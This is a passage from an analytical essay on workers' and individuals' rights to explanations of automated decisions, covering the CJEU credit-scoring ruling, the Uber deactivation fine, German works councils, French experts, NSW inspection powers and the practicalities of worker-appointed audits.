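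The Court of Justice of the European Union focused on what the woman could understand. It held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for people to see which of their data it used and how. A formula alone doesn't meet this requirement, nor does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation.

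The Court held that if a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling also struck down an Austrian rule that normally let companies refuse access when a trade secret was at stake.

The woman can act on a sentence such as "with two more years at the same address, you would have passed", but she can't tell whether it is true. An expert with the formula and a year of scores could check it, but the woman probably couldn't follow the calculation. Wachter and colleagues' experiment showed that even a true counterfactual can miss discrimination. The ruling therefore gives people something they can use to object, and leaves the checking to an authority or a court.

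That can take a long time. The Austrian courts first ruled in the woman's favour in October 2019, more than five years before the judgment in Luxembourg. Regulators aren't necessarily faster. The French data protection authority received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers in 2020 and passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for blocking drivers' accounts with no human involved, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) calls it the second-largest penalty under European privacy law. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022, and Uber plans to appeal, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). A driver whom the software blocked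 in 2018 may well have found other work by the time anyone with access to the system established what had happened.

### Experts chosen by workers

In Germany, France and the Australian state of New South Wales, the law lets worker representatives inspect workplace technology themselves or bring in inspectors, without waiting for a regulator.

German works councils have the most leverage. An employer can't introduce software that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance until the works council agrees or a conciliation committee settles the matter. The works council can therefore hold up a tool until it gets satisfactory answers. Since June 2021, the law has also presumed that a works council needs an expert whenever it has to assess the introduction or use of AI. Before that, the employer could argue that the council could manage without one.

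Even with the presumption, the council and the employer have to agree on who the expert is and what the expert will examine and charge, and the employer pays. If they can't agree, the council has to go to the labour court. The presumption covers only AI, so they may also disagree about whether a particular scoring program counts. Stan's point that most of the tools in the OECD survey aren't AI suggests that this disagreement could come up often, although a works council can still try to show that it needs an expert for ordinary software.

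In France, the staff committee of a company with at least 50 employees can appoint an accredited expert when the employer introduces new technology. The employer pays 80% of the bill and the committee pays 20% from its own budget, which gives the committee some reason to watch the cost. The employer must also by law give the expert the information needed for the job, so the expert can ask for documents directly. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's AI tools because the company had started a pilot before it finished consulting its staff committee. Without such sanctions, even an excellent expert report may reach the committee after the system is already running.

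New South Wales chose to build on its health and safety law. NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026) would let a permit holder demand "reasonable assistance to access and inspect a digital work system". The system must be relevant to a suspected breach of the law, such as excessive monitoring or discriminatory decisions. According to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws*, permit holders are usually union representatives and must give between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice.

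Parliament passed the bill, but the inspections couldn't start immediately. The act received assent on 18 February 2026, and at first only the provisions on developing guidelines took effect, according to *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)* by SafeWork NSW, the state's safety regulator. SafeWork NSW has to write those guidelines after a consultation, described in its *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines*. Permit holders then have to wait another month before using the new power, according to DLA Piper's *New South Wales government passes nation-first work health and safety obligations*.

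The guidelines could determine how useful the inspection power is. Pinsent Masons quotes an account of "reasonable assistance" under which a business either lets the permit holder inspect the system or explains how it functions, so that the inspection is meaningful. An inspector who opens a warehouse system's settings can see whether it deducts points for toilet breaks, while one who gets an explanation learns only what the company chooses to mention. Permit holders must also suspect a breach before they can use the power, which is hard when nobody has seen the rule involved. A German works council, by contrast, can ask questions before the employer installs a system.

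### What people do with the information

A works council that asks how a tool works usually asks the employer, who may have to ask the vendor. At each step, the description can lose detail or become more flattering. Many managers in the OECD survey couldn't follow how their own tools worked, so even an honest employer may have little to pass on. The Austrian credit case shows that a company's description can be wrong about the decision it is supposed to explain, and representatives who have only the description are unlikely to discover the error.

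Worker representatives can still achieve a good deal without understanding the model. Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (2023) compared telecoms call centres in Germany and Norway, and found that representatives in both countries had negotiated limits on algorithmic management. Representatives need to know that a software score exists and what the employer wants to do with it, but they don't need the model's parameters to agree that managers may not discipline anyone because of the score, or that the software will report results for teams and not individuals. Such an agreement could have helped the British call-centre workers whom Pannini and Benassi surveyed. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of information, though, because German and Norwegian representatives also have legal rights and bargaining power that many British workers lack.

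Limits like these work best when the objection is to using a score. If the objection is bias or inaccuracy, somebody has to test the score.

For individuals, the main question is whether an explanation helps them spot a wrong decision or just makes them accept it. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 participants to judge automated decisions in a loan application scenario. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made them consider the procedure fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on either judgement. But the experiment measured how fair the process seemed, not whether participants could spot a wrong decision. The participants also had less at stake than a courier who has just lost an account.

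In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues and by Schoeffer and colleagues, explanations didn't reliably help people review decisions about others. Workers may catch more factual errors than those reviewers did, because they know their own records. They would probably be no better at catching a proxy for sex or race, because each worker sees only their own case.

The number of complaints doesn't show whether explanations help workers recognise mistaken decisions. Suppose software blocks 200 couriers, half of them by mistake. Without explanations, couriers contest 40 of the mistaken blocks and 40 of the justified ones. With explanations, the total falls from 80 to 50. If those 50 are 45 mistaken blocks and 5 justified ones, the explanations helped couriers decide which blocks to contest. If they are 25 of each, the explanations led more couriers to accept mistakes. Either way, the company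 would report 30 fewer complaints. An evaluation under the directive could tell the two cases apart if someone re-examined a random sample of blocks, including uncontested ones.

Contesting a decision can be worthwhile. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of them were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer, but the results suggest that mistaken deactivations are not rare. In such cases, a worker needs to know the specific accusation and reach someone who can reverse the decision, much more than they need an account of how the model works.

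### An expert who answers to workers

A representative could hire an expert to check whether the company's description is true, which neither a courier nor a works council can do alone. The expert would examine the system as an auditor does, but the workers would choose the questions and receive the answers. The expert would have the technical knowledge that the fourth camp lacks and, unlike many paid auditors, would be independent of management.

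An expert audit would work only if the expert could see more than the workers can. An expert who gets the same twelve-page description as the works council can point out what is missing, but can't tell whether the rest is accurate. Checking that requires test access, records of past decisions or both. A sensible agreement on a scoring tool would let the expert submit invented employee profiles to the version in use and compare a random sample of real decisions with the documented rule. This might take days for a simple score, but for a model that reads free text it could take weeks and still miss something.

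Cost limits access to experts, especially in small workplaces. Suppose an expert charges €1,200 a day and needs ten days. The €12,000 bill works out to €2.40 per worker at a platform with 5,000 workers, but €240 per worker at a company with 50. The directive's 250-worker threshold makes sense from the platform's point of view, but it excludes small workplaces, whose representatives are the least likely to have their own specialist. Works councils that deal with the same vendor's tool could share an expert, and large unions are well placed to organise this.

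An expert can usually report a finding without revealing the formula behind it, so confidentiality need not be a large obstacle in practice. The employer may insist that the formula stay secret, and German law requires works council members and their experts to protect business secrets. But a finding such as "ten days of sick leave lower the score by as much as three customer complaints" gives workers what they need for bargaining and reveals very little to a competitor. If the employer claims that even the finding is secret, the ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case suggests that, for personal data, the disputed material could go to an authority or a court, which would decide. The directive likewise lets courts order platforms to disclose confidential evidence, with measures to protect it.

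Workers then have to trust a verdict they can't check, as they would with any auditor. Experts also have an incentive to please whoever chose or paid them, whether by confirming a union's suspicions or by finding nothing wrong with a vendor's system. In either case, the expert should fix the questions and methods in advance, report results even when they disappoint the client, and describe the tests well enough for the employer's specialists to repeat them.

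Skill may be scarcer than money, since few people can test a model, read a collective agreement and explain both to warehouse staff. A union with no technical people will struggle even to choose a good consultant. The expert also has to return when the tool changes. A works council that approves a tool in March has no assurance about the version the vendor installs in September, unless the agreement requires a new test after significant changes.

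The hardest limit is that many workplaces have no representatives. In Germany, fewer than one in ten eligible private workplaces have a works council, though those workplaces tend to be large and employ roughly two in five private-sector employees. Other private-sector employees have the individual rights in the table, but no representative entitled to appoint an expert. Job applicants are even worse off because works councils represent employees. A council can object to a biased hiring tool on applicants' behalf, and German councils have a say in the guidelines for selecting staff, but rejected applicants can't vote out council members who fail to object. A larger budget for experts or a more detailed notice wouldn't change that, so applicants will continue to depend on regulators and courts to use access that applicants themselves lack.
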